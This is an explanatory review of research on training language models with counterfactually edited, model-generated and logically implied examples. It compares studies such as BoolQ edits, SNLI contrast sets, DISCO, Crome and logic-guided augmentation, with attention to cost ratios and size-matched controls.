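Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had workers edit BoolQ's yes/no questions to get more training data for the same money. The workers changed up to four words of a question to reverse its answer. For example, "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" (no) became a question about whether there was a season 3 (yes). The researchers also asked workers to keep editing until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had little confidence in the right answer, which differs from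 how Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers dropped those on which people disagreed. This process expanded about 4,000 seed questions into 17,000.

Let the price of a new question be 1 and the price of an edit be r, the *cost ratio*. A cluster consists of one seed question and its c − 1 edits, so C clusters cost

$$b = (1 + (c-1)\,r) \times C$$

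and contain c × C questions. With a budget of 1,500 and clusters of four, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Cost ratio | Cost of one cluster | Clusters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.99 | 754 | about 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 536 | about 2,100 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 375 | 1,500 |

The whole budget covers 1,500 new questions, regardless of the ratio. At a ratio of 0.33, the choice is therefore between 1,500 unrelated questions and 3,000 questions in clusters.

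Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sets of both kinds and tested it on 339 BoolQ edits from the expert-written contrast sets, 260 yes/no questions from the MultiRC dataset, and ordinary BoolQ questions. Clusters gave better results when the ratio was about 0.6 or lower. At 0.33, they were about 10% better on the expert edits and 5% better on MultiRC. At 0.6, the gains were 9% and 4.5% according to the paper's summary, but 3–5% according to one of its captions. With only 260 questions, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the smaller gains could be partly due to chance.

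At a ratio of 1.0, where both training sets contain 1,500 questions, the two kinds of set did about equally well. The advantage at lower ratios therefore seems to come from having more questions. Edits were roughly as good as new questions, so they were worth buying if they cost less.

An appendix compares larger training sets. The full edited set has 9,727 training questions, about as many as BoolQ's own.

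| RoBERTa trained on | BoolQ | Crowdworkers' edits | Expert edits | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| Edited set | 78.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| Both | 85.5 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 78.8 |

Training on the crowdworkers' edits raised accuracy on other crowdworkers' edits by almost ten points but made no detectable difference on the experts' edits (a loss of 1.8 points on 339 questions). One would expect this if the model had partly learned how one group of people edits questions. Some of the ten-point gain also arose because the workers aimed their edits at a model trained on BoolQ. The gain on MultiRC shows that the edited set taught something beyond editing habits, but MultiRC questions are unedited, so this too is only a gain in accuracy. Training on both sets gave the best results on edits and on MultiRC, but it used twice as many questions, and there was no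 control of that size.

Khashabi and colleagues also scored groups of four related questions, counting a group as correct only if all four answers were correct. RoBERTa scored 17 points below people on this measure, a wider gap than in accuracy on individual questions.

### The size-matched control on MNLI

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether training on the 2019 SNLI edits improves generalization. They trained RoBERTa on a set of 8,300 pairs that included the edits, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 seed pairs alone. They drew five samples of the ordinary pairs and ran each training set 20 times with varied settings. They then tested the models on MNLI, which is a harder test because its premises come from ten kinds of text, while SNLI's are all photo captions.

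The median model trained with edits did no better on MNLI than the median model trained on ordinary pairs, though both did better than models trained on the seeds. Joshi and He (2021) made a similar comparison in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. RoBERTa scored 73.8% after training on ordinary pairs and 70.0% after training on edited ones, while BERT, which had less pretraining, scored 59.7% and 60.2% respectively. In their experiments, the edits helped on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

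In the inference experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, training with edits beat a size-matched control by almost 12 points on test pairs from the same editing process. On MNLI, with the same training pairs and a control of the same size, the advantage disappeared. If the edits had taught a model to read inference pairs properly, it should have done better on both test sets.

MNLI is an imperfect test of this, because workers wrote it in much the same way as SNLI and left similar clues. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) examined a sample of 8,500 MNLI pairs in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* and found that 407 of the 461 uses of "no" were in contradictions. A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction will often be right on MNLI too, so a model that has unlearned this shortcut could be better and still score the same.

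The negation test is evidence against that reading. It adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis. The phrase doesn't change the correct label, but it contains "not". RoBERTa did worse on these examples after training with edits than after training on ordinary pairs or on the seeds alone. Joshi and He measured 49.6% accuracy with edits and 57.5% without. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the model's association of negation with contradiction. The reasoning about "horror" doesn't apply to "not", because editors add "not" to change labels.

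Adding an irrelevant phrase tests whether a model keeps its answer, whereas the edits train it to change its answer. So training against one kind of inconsistency appears to have made another kind worse. On most of Huang and colleagues' other diagnostic tests, models trained on the edits and models trained on ordinary pairs performed similarly.

They also measured how much distinct text each training set contains. An edited pair repeats most of its seed, so the edited set has less variety for its size.

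| Training set | Distinct words | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 6,200 | 60,200 |
| 8,300 pairs including edits | 4,800 | 42,500 |
| 1,700 seed pairs | 3,500 | 21,500 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the edits improved results on MNLI over the seeds alone because they roughly doubled the number of four-word sequences. This is plausible, but variety can't be the only factor, since the ordinary pairs had 40% more sequences than the edited set and no clear advantage on MNLI. Later work attributes the weak results to the narrow range of changes that editors make.

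### The disputed cost of an edit

A size-matched control assumes that an edit costs as much as a new example. For someone with a fixed budget, the fair comparison is between training sets that cost the same. The SNLI training set has 1,666 clusters, each with one original pair and four edits. If an edit costs r times as much as a new pair, the set costs as much as 1,666 × (1 + 4r) new pairs. That is 8,330 if r is 1, but only about 3,900 if r is one third. Huang and colleagues did not train a model on 3,900 ordinary pairs, and a model trained on the edits might have outperformed it. They acknowledge this, and their conclusion that buying edits for training has no obvious value assumes that an edit takes about as long to write as a new example.

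Khashabi and colleagues got their ratio of 0.33 by dividing the $0.20 they paid per edited question by the $0.60 they guessed a new one might cost. They did not know what BoolQ's questions had cost. They also assumed that workers write the questions from scratch, which they say may not hold when a dataset starts from existing questions.

Huang and colleagues rely on timings from Bowman and colleagues, who had 19 professional annotators write inference examples in several ways. Some started from empty text boxes, and others from boxes that already held the premise or a similar sentence, which they could edit. All took three to four minutes to write three hypotheses, so the existing text saved no time. But these annotators were not editing a finished example to change its label, and the result may not apply to people who are.

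The pilot timings from 2019 suggest an even higher cost for edits. Revising one SNLI sentence took four minutes, about three times as long as the annotators needed to write one new hypothesis. At a ratio of 3, the budget of 1,500 would cover only 600 questions in clusters of four. The comparison is rough because crowdworkers did one job and trained professionals did the other. Estimates of the ratio range from a third to three, so an argument based on cost requires timing both jobs with the same workers on the same task.

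Two of the findings do not depend on what the edits cost. Bowman and colleagues compared training sets of 8,500 pairs each. A model that saw only the hypotheses scored 40.4% when annotators wrote them by editing copies of the premise, compared with 57.9% when they wrote them from scratch, so the edited data had fewer spurious correlations. Yet RoBERTa models first trained on the edited data averaged 69.6 on eight other language tasks, compared with 72.2 for models first trained on the data written from scratch. On the negation test, adding edits to the seed pairs also made RoBERTa worse.

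Language models can now write edits cheaply, so the argument about wages matters less, but experiments still need a control. *Macro* (2026) compares a model trained on original examples with one trained on the originals plus up to one model-written edit of each, so the second model also has more data. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trains on model-written edits and includes the human-edited SNLI pairs from 2019 among its tests, so the training and test edits at least come from different editors.

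## Why narrow edits fail and whether varied ones help

An edit changes one part of an example and leaves the rest alone. This teaches a model to ignore the word "horror", but Joshi and He argue that it is also why edits help less than expected on inference. Suppose a premise says that a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis that the two children near the lady are eating something, and an editor can turn this hypothesis into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, as "horror" did, so a simple classifier trained on the pair gives it no weight. But changing "two" to "three" also produces a contradiction, which a classifier that ignores numbers will miss.

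### Partial edits in a linear model

Joshi and He make the argument exact with a small linear model. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has robust features x_r, whose relation to the label never changes, and spurious features x_s, whose relation to the label may be different at test time:

$$x_r = y\mu_r + \text{noise}, \qquad x_s = y\mu_s + \text{noise}$$

The noise has variance 1, and the vectors μ_r and μ_s both have length 1. The model predicts y from a weighted sum of the features, with the weights that minimise squared error on unlimited training data.

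Without edits, nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups of features, and the weights are μ_r/3 and μ_s/3. An ideal edit changes x_r to the value it would have under the opposite label and leaves x_s unchanged. The spurious features then occur equally often with both labels. The weights become μ_r/2 and 0, so the model stops relying on the spurious features without anyone having to identify them.

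Suppose instead that editors change only some of the robust features, x_r1, and never touch the others, x_r2. Now x_r2 also occurs equally often with both labels, so the model drops it along with x_s. Let a be the share of the robust signal that the edits cover, which is the squared length of the part of μ_r belonging to x_r1. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the output of the ideal model, on test data where x_s is unrelated to the label. The error is 1/6 without edits, and with partial edits it is

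$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

This equals 1/6 when a is one half, so edits that cover less than half of the robust signal do more harm than good. Accuracy breaks even at the same point. The paper puts the threshold at about 0.767, but its proof leaves out a term by treating x_r1 and x_r2 as uncorrelated in the test data, although both depend on the label. The figures below follow from the model's assumptions and do not appear in the paper.

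| Share of the robust signal edited | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No edits | 76.0 |
| 25% | 69.1 |
| 50% | 76.0 |
| 75% | 80.7 |
| 100% | 84.1 |

The threshold depends heavily on whether the spurious correlation holds in the test data. If it reversed, the model trained without edits would be right only half the time, and edits covering any part of the signal would help. If it held exactly as in training, that model would score 92.1%, and even complete edits would lower accuracy. MNLI, which shares some of SNLI's clues, lies somewhere in between.

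### Training on one kind of edit

To look for the same problem in real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits from 2019 into six perturbation types. Lexical edits replace a few words with others of the same part of speech, such as "swimming" with "running". Phrase replacements are broader, such as changing "saw" to "had just met". Insertions and deletions only add or remove words, and the other two types change numbers or negation. Lexical edits, phrase replacements and insertions make up 84% of the sorted examples, while negation makes up only 3%.

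One study trained RoBERTa on 700 seed examples and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a control trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs.

| Trained on | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Number | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
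| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by about 4 points but lowered it on lexical edits by about 7. Training on lexical edits also helped on its own type but did worse than training on ordinary data on the other five. Phrase replacements were the exception, and training on them helped on three other types. Joshi and He attribute this to the category's breadth, since replacing a phrase often includes replacing a word.

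A repeat of the experiment on five different samples of SNLI, reported in an appendix, weakens part of this result. The models trained on lexical edits beat the control on all six types, including insertions (74.0 against 71.4). Only training on insertions still did worse than training on ordinary data, with 71.1 against 75.1 on lexical edits and 57.8 against 66.8 on negation, where the test has just 80 examples. So there is good evidence that training on lexical edits or insertions helps most on the same type of edit, but the evidence that a narrow set of edits is worse than none comes mainly from insertions.

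The harm also depends on the share of edits in the training set. In another experiment, edits were 10% of 7,000 training examples instead of half of 1,400. Training on insertions then did no worse than the control on any type of edit, but its gain on insertions shrank to less than one point.

In BoolQ, training on some types of edit improves accuracy on others. Adding 683 lexical edits to the training set, in place of ordinary questions, raised accuracy on phrase replacements from 69.0 to 80.8, while training on phrase replacements themselves raised it only to 75.6. Negation edits raised accuracy on negation by 10 points but slightly lowered it on lexical edits and phrase replacements.

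If narrowness is the problem, a more varied set of the same size should work better. Joshi and He started with only insertions and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types and exceeded the control's when all six were included. This is the most direct evidence that variety helps, but starting with insertions overstates the benefit, because each added type also reduced the share of insertions, the only type that had clearly done harm.

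Collecting more edits did not have the same effect. The edits' advantage on MNLI disappeared with larger training sets, and training on more BoolQ edits lowered the score on MultiRC. Joshi and He suspect that workers keep making the same few kinds of change, so a larger set adds little variety.

### Biases that the edits made worse

Editors' habits can also strengthen spurious correlations that were already in the data. Hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions even more often in the edited SNLI set than in the seed examples. Models trained on edits scored 55.7% on MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for the control. These MNLI sentences were written naturally, so the strange phrase added in the negation test does not fully explain the models' weakness on that test.

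Word overlap followed the same pattern. When more than 90% of a hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, the label is usually entailment, and this happens more often in the edited set than in the seeds. Joshi and He tried to measure the effect with HANS, a test designed to detect models that rely on overlap. Both kinds of model scored below 10% on its non-entailed examples, so the test could not show whether one relied on overlap more than the other.

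Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, keep the edits but change the training. They call the neglect of unedited features myopia and add two penalties to the loss. One pushes the model towards features that work equally well on the original and the edited data. The other penalises differences between the model's internal representations of an original and its edit, in the parts that don't affect the prediction. RoBERTa's average accuracy on MNLI rose from 71.0% to 72.7%. On sentiment, BERT gained 1.1 points on outside datasets but did worse on the related pairs that a consistency test would use, falling from 92.3% to 89.2% on edited reviews and from 88.9% to 84.7% on the originals.

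### DISCO: many edits, filtered by a second model

A language model can propose far more changes to a sentence than a crowdworker can. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to edit premises from SNLI. A parser split each premise into phrases, and GPT-3 replaced each phrase so that the premise and hypothesis would fit a different label. Simple rules then removed edits that relied on negation words or copied too much of the hypothesis, the two biases that Joshi and He had found. Finally, a larger teacher model trained for natural language inference kept only edits that clearly raised the probability of the new label.

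People judged that 83.1% of a sample of GPT-3's edits had the intended label, about the same as for the human edits from 2019 (82.6%). GPT-3's edits repeated each other's wording much less, scoring 0.23 compared with 0.79 for the human edits, on a scale where 1 is the most repetitive.

Chen and colleagues also measured contrast consistency, using one edit per original. They used the human-edited pairs from 2019 and two new test sets that GPT-3 edited and people labelled. The originals in one new set are difficult SNLI examples, and those in the other come from WANLI, a dataset that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled.

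| RoBERTa trained on | Examples | Human-edited pairs | SNLI pairs, GPT-3 edits | WANLI pairs, GPT-3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI sample | 100,000 | 59.1 | 51.1 | 39.3 |
| Sample and human edits | 108,330 | 63.6 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Sample and DISCO | 165,418 | 64.1 | 60.3 | 47.7 |
| DISCO only | 75,000 | 66.5 | 63.1 | 48.3 |

The third row has no size-matched control, but in the last row, a model trained only on DISCO's 75,000 examples beat one trained on 100,000 ordinary examples on all three sets of pairs and all ten of the paper's other tests. More data therefore can't explain the gain, which was 12.0 points on the SNLI pairs edited by GPT-3 and 7.4 on those edited by people. Familiarity with GPT-3's style may account for some of the larger gain, but the smaller one shows that the benefit carried over to other editors.

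Unlike the SNLI edits in Joshi and He's experiments, DISCO's edits also helped on tests where the answer should stay the same. Accuracy rose from 69.5% to 76.3% on stress tests that add distracting or noisy text, and from 65.8% to 70.7% on HANS.

Variety is only one possible reason for DISCO's advantage. Chen and colleagues chose their seeds from the ambiguous part of SNLI because earlier work had found that such examples make models more robust, whereas the control used a random sample. The teacher had also trained on MNLI and two other inference datasets, so using it to filter the edits could pass on information from those datasets. This matters most for the tests drawn from MNLI, where DISCO's advantage was only about one point. A stricter control would use ordinary examples chosen from the same ambiguous pool and filtered by the same teacher.

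### Rewriting the whole sentence

In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated new sentences instead of making small edits. Their program picks out the things a film review mentions, such as the film, the talents and the source material. A version of GPT-2 trained only on text of the opposite sentiment then writes a sentence that must include them. In one example, a complaint that a film of *Wuthering Heights* wasted its cast became praise for how the film made the source material its own.

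This study has a true size-matched control. Every training set had 8,173 sentences, and all but one included 2,203 edited sentences. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy, averaged over 30 runs. The contrast sets are the expert edits by Gardner and colleagues.

| Source of the edits | Contrast sets | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 86.9 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Automatic antonym swaps | 89.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
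| Rewritten sentences | 90.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Crowdworkers' small edits | 92.8 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The rewritten sentences beat the automatic antonym swaps in every comparison, but they beat small edits by people only on Yelp, and only slightly. Rewriting freely seems to have made up for the weaknesses of automatic editing more than for any weakness of small edits. The rewritten sentences also raised accuracy by 1.7 points on SST-2, another set of film reviews. That figure is less reliable, because the GPT-2 models that wrote the sentences had been trained on SST-2, including its test examples.

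Looser rewrites sometimes did worse. Those that stayed closer to the original did slightly better on the contrast sets, Twitter and Amazon, and sentences written without the required words did worse on nearly every test. When Howard and colleagues increased the number of rewrites from 4,732 to 7,489, accuracy levelled off on Amazon and kept rising only on the contrast sets, which are film reviews.

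The labels were also poor. Howard and colleagues checked 50 rewrites and found that only about half had changed the sentiment. If that rate held throughout, more than 1,000 of the 8,173 training sentences had a doubtful label. Surprisingly, the method still helped, and checking the labels might have made it help more.

### Changing the irrelevant part instead

The edits so far change the label and leave the spurious features alone. Another approach is to change a spurious feature and keep the label. In Joshi and He's linear model, these edits lead to the ideal weights if they cover all the spurious features, and they never make a robust feature look irrelevant. If they miss a spurious feature, the model keeps using it. Narrow edits that change the label, by contrast, can make the model stop using a robust feature.

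In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to hospital notes. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain doctors, so a classifier can learn to diagnose from a doctor's writing style. They used records of similar patients to estimate what each note would have looked like if a different doctor had written it. On notes from other hospitals, precision rose by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8.

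In a second experiment, Feder and colleagues sampled restaurant reviews from CEBaB so that mentioning food was correlated with a good or bad rating, then tested classifiers on data where this correlation had changed. GPT-4 wrote the additional training reviews.

| Added to the original reviews | Number added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.64 |
| Rewrites in the style of a random review | 1,000 | 0.62 |
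| Rewrites in the style of a review with the same ratings | 926 | 0.70 |
| As above, but from a review that differs in mentioning food | 2,537 | 0.75 |

The two middle rows differ little in size, so the 8 points between them come from matching the ratings. The final 5 points are harder to interpret because the last set has almost three times as many rewrites. Giving more weight to reviews that go against the correlation reached 0.68 with no new text.

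The drawback is that someone must name the spurious feature in advance, which label-changing edits do not require.

### Newer methods and larger models

Writing valid edits is still difficult. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) report in *iFlip* that language models often fail to change the label in a single attempt, and they let the model revise its edit in response to feedback. In *Macro*'s tests, one rival method's edits lowered accuracy on both datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%, so poor edits can be worse than none.

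Several recent methods also restrict the edits by design. For inference, *SALAD* (2025) edits only between entailment and contradiction, leaving out neutral. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the two-word phrases most closely tied to a label and has a language model edit premises until each phrase occurs with conflicting labels. This should weaken the targeted clues, but it has the limitation that Joshi and He describe, because a common clue can also be a good one. *CoBA* (2025) instead gives up minimal edits to address several biases at once.

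In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, as *reward models*. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train chat models. It can learn to prefer answers merely because they are long or well formatted. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to make answers better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained the reward model to prefer the better version. They also paired answers with an unrelated question and labelled them a tie, because neither answered it. This method, called Crome, trains a model to disregard irrelevant differences between answers as well as respond to relevant ones.

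On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 81.2% after ordinary training and 87.8% with Crome. Crome adds its generated pairs to the ordinary training data, and the comparison has no control trained on equally many pairs. RRM, a rival method that also adds artificial pairs, reached 82.5%, so the amount of data alone is an unlikely explanation for the gain, though still a possible one. Every version of Crome with ties did better than the version trained only on improved and worsened answers.

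Srivastava and colleagues also tested the reward models on reWordBench, which paraphrases the text or adds irrelevant material. Crome was not trained directly on these changes, so the test gives some evidence about whether the benefit extends to new kinds of inconsistency. The figures below come from a version in which the open model Gemma 3 27B wrote the edits. The last column is calculated from the other two.

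| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 60.0 | 25.6% |
| RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 | 21.6% |
| Crome | 85.2 | 67.9 | 20.3% |

Crome lost less accuracy to rewording than the ordinarily trained model did, which suggests some transfer. It beat RRM on the reworded text mostly because it was more accurate in general. All three models still lost at least a fifth of their accuracy when the wording changed.

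The training method may matter as much as the examples. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) studies a related skill, working out what a program would have done if something had been different. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's answers improved on familiar kinds of program, but not on unfamiliar ones or on math word problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, improved performance on both the unfamiliar programs and the word problems, even though all the training problems were code. This task differs from keeping answers consistent across edited pairs, so the result is a reason to test reinforcement learning on consistency but only weak evidence that it would help.

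## Training on logically implied questions

Edited examples require one person to write them and another to check their new labels. A program can generate implied questions without this work, because their labels follow from answers already in the dataset. For example, if a photograph comes with the question "What room is this?" and the answer "bathroom", the program can add "Is this a kitchen?" with the answer "no". However, a model trained on these questions may learn to answer the ones the program writes without becoming more consistent on other implied questions.

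### Deriving one question from another

In *Are Red Roses Red?*, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote such a program for two datasets. One of them, VQA, contains questions about photographs. The program analyses the grammar of each VQA question and its answer, then produces three kinds of yes/no questions.

| Kind | Original question and answer | Implied question and answer | Share of VQA covered |
|---|---|---|---|
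| Equivalence | Who painted the wall? Man | Did the man paint the wall? Yes | 56.8% |
| Necessary condition | How many birds? 1 | Are there any birds? Yes | 50.2% |
| Mutual exclusion | What room is this? Bathroom | Is this a kitchen? No | 34.6% |

The other dataset, SQuAD, has questions about paragraphs, and every answer must be a phrase from the paragraph, which rules out yes/no questions. The program therefore turns the question and answer into a statement and asks about a different part of it. "When did Zhenjin die?" with the answer "1285" becomes "Who died in 1285?" with the answer "Zhenjin". The first answer doesn't strictly imply the second, because a paragraph could mention two people who died that year.

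Ribeiro and colleagues had crowdworkers check 100 implied questions from each dataset, showing them the original question and answer but not the photograph or paragraph. The workers were willing to answer 99% of the VQA questions and 95% of the SQuAD ones, and 97% of their answers were right for each dataset. They were willing to answer only 13% and 4% of ordinary questions about the same photograph or paragraph. So the original answer usually determines the answer to the implied question, at least as people read it.

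The researchers then measured how often a model that had answered a question correctly also got the implied question right. Three VQA models did so 72% to 75% of the time, and four SQuAD models 71% to 73%, although a SQuAD answer counted as consistent if it shared any word with the expected one. In VQA, the models did worst on mutual exclusion questions, getting 42% to 50% right, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was lowest when the question raised a correct count by one, as in the earlier example of the birds. The model with a counting module got only 22.4% of these right. Numbers appear in 12.3% of VQA's answers but in 0.3% of its questions, so the models had learned to produce numbers but had rarely had to interpret them in a question.

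### Retraining on the implied questions

For each training question that had implications, Ribeiro and colleagues added one implied question to the training set, then retrained the models. They tested the retrained models on new questions from the same program and on implied questions that crowdworkers had written without seeing the program's rules. Each cell shows the score before and after retraining.

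| Model | Ordinary test | Program's questions | Workers' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA (VQA) | 61.5 → 60.8 | 72.7 → 94.4 | 73.0 → 75.6 |
| Count (VQA) | 65.2 → 64.8 | 75.0 → 94.1 | 73.8 → 77.3 |
| BAN (VQA) | 64.5 → 64.6 | 72.4 → 95.0 | 72.3 → 77.9 |
| BiDAF (SQuAD) | 77.9 → 76.4 | 72.1 → 79.1 | 68.2 → 70.9 |
| BiDAF with ELMo (SQuAD) | 81.3 → 80.7 | 72.9 → 81.2 | 70.7 → 70.6 |
| R-Net (SQuAD) | 79.5 → 79.5 | 70.9 → 79.8 | 66.5 → 68.1 |
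| Mnemonic Reader (SQuAD) | 81.5 → 81.3 | 72.2 → 81.5 | 68.7 → 73.9 |

On VQA, the average gain was 21 points on the program's questions and 4 points on the workers' questions. On SQuAD, the average gains were 8 and 2 points, respectively. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the way the program writes questions.

The workers wrote some kinds of questions that the program never produces. Some contained negations, and every model was very inconsistent on these. Others required common sense, such as a question about whether the buses have two levels after the answer "double decker". But some of the workers' questions resembled the program's, and the scores combine both kinds, so even the small gain may come partly from familiar patterns. The study also had no control model trained on an equally large dataset, though the extra questions enlarged the VQA training set by up to two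 thirds.

Ribeiro and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they also tested SAAA on GQA, an image dataset with its own implied questions, many about spatial relations such as left and right. Consistency rose from 59.3% to 64.7%, while accuracy fell by one point. A different group had built GQA's test with different rules, so some of the benefit carried over.

### Symmetric and transitive questions

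Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, combined generated questions with a penalty for inconsistent answers. Earlier work had applied similar methods to natural language inference. Kang and colleagues (2018) generated extra training pairs from logic and stored knowledge, and Minervini and Riedel (2018) searched for examples on which a given model broke a logical rule and trained against them. The 2019 paper *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* turned such rules into a penalty. Related examples can be easier to generate for inference than for question answering, because if one sentence contradicts another, the reverse is also true and a program need only swap them, whereas questions have to be rewritten.

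Asai and Hajishirzi used two rules. *Symmetry* means that a question and its opposite must get opposite answers. If the Sun appears larger from Mercury than from Earth, then the answer to "Which planet would the sun appear smaller?" must be Earth. *Transitivity* chains causes. If a tsunami makes wood more moist, and moist wood weathers more, then a tsunami causes more weathering.

They created symmetric questions in three ways: replacing a word with its antonym, adding "not", or removing it. Annotators went through the 500 most frequent verbs, 50 verb phrases and 500 adjectives in two of the datasets, picked those with a direction, such as "increase", and wrote their opposites. This produced only 64 antonym pairs. The program then assigned the new label, and the method depended on the dataset:

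- QuaRel offers two answers to a question about physical properties, so the new label is the other answer.
- HotpotQA's comparison questions name two things, such as two magazines, and ask which one fits a description. The new label is the one that was not the original answer.
- WIQA asks how one event in a process affects another, with the answers "more", "less" and "no effect". Reversing either the cause or the effect swaps "more" and "less", reversing both leaves the answer alone, and "no effect" always stays.

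The WIQA rule assumes that causes work equally in both directions, which is not always true. More water may help a plant that has too little, while less water would help one that has too much. For transitive questions, the program looked for pairs of WIQA questions in which the effect in the first was the cause in the second. If the answer to the first was "more", the combined question received the answer to the second.

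Asai and Hajishirzi added only a random sample of the generated questions, because adding all of them could have changed the character of the training set. They added about 24,700 questions to WIQA's roughly 30,000 originals, about 840 to QuaRel's roughly 2,000, and about 3,500 to HotpotQA's roughly 90,000.

### The penalty and its late start

Their training loss is the usual loss for wrong answers plus a weighted penalty for each rule. The penalty for a symmetric pair is

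$$L_{\text{sym}} = |\log p(a \mid q) - \log p(a' \mid q')|$$

where a is the gold label of question q, and a′ is the label of the opposite question q′. (Both probabilities also depend on the paragraph, which the formula leaves out here.) If the model gives its two correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the penalty is log 3, or about 1.1. If it gives both 0.9, the penalty is zero, but it is also zero if it gives both 0.1.

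The model can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming less confident in a right answer as well as by correcting a wrong one. Early in training, when most answers are poor, there is little reason to expect the change to be an improvement. Asai and Hajishirzi set the penalty's weight to zero until the model's answers were accurate enough for the penalty to help. On HotpotQA, they trained for three passes over the original data, then three more with the generated questions and the penalty.

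For a transitive triple, the penalty compares the combined question with the product of the other two probabilities:

$$L_{\text{trans}} = |\log p(a_1 \mid q_1) + \log p(a_2 \mid q_2) - \log p(a_3 \mid q_3)|$$

This penalty is stricter than the rule it is meant to enforce. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of the first two answers and 0.95 to the third. These probabilities don't break the rule, because a conclusion can be more certain than the particular chain of reasons leading to it. The penalty is still about 0.4, because 0.95 is higher than 0.8 × 0.8.

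### What reduced the violations

The table shows the share of cases in which RoBERTa's answers broke a rule, followed by its accuracy in brackets (F1 for HotpotQA).

| Training | WIQA | QuaRel | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 12.0 (77.5) | 19.2 (80.0) | 65.2 (75.5) |
| With generated questions | 6.0 (78.3) | 13.3 (84.7) | 6.3 (78.0) |
| With generated questions and penalty | 5.8 (78.5) | 10.3 (85.0) | 7.2 (76.9) |

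Most of the gain came from the generated questions. They account for 6.0 of the 6.2 points on WIQA and about two thirds of the total on QuaRel. On HotpotQA, the penalty made both consistency and accuracy slightly worse. WIQA's original training set already contains some related questions, so Asai and Hajishirzi also tested the penalty there without the generated questions. Violations fell only from 12.0% to 11.4%.

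Asai and Hajishirzi also tested whether any extra data would have had the same effect, using questions with words replaced by synonyms, which keeps the answer the same. On WIQA this left violations at 12.3%, so the logical content of the new questions mattered. The QuaRel result is less clear, because synonyms alone reduced violations from 19.2% to 14.5%, most of the way to the 13.5% that generated questions reached in the same comparison. QuaRel has only about 2,000 original training questions, so the model may simply have needed more examples. With 20% of the original training data, the full method raised accuracy by more than 12 points on WIQA and 14 on QuaRel.

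The test relations came from the same two rules as the training questions. This matters most on HotpotQA, where the original model broke the symmetry rule in 65.2% of cases because it usually gave the same answer whether or not the question contained "not". When asked which of two plants is not native to Asia, it named the one that is, apparently because the words "native to" appear near that plant's name in the paragraph. A model can correct this by learning to give the other answer whenever the question contains "not". The fall to 6.3% shows that RoBERTa learned to do this for paragraphs it had not seen, but not that it became more consistent under any rule other than symmetry.

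Researchers now use the same kinds of rule to test chat models. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models' preferences between options satisfy transitivity, commutativity and negation invariance.

### The reversal curse

In all of these experiments, the question comes with a paragraph or photograph, so the model can look up each answer there. A chat model often has to answer from facts that appeared only in its training data. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model that has learned such a fact in one direction can also state it in the other.

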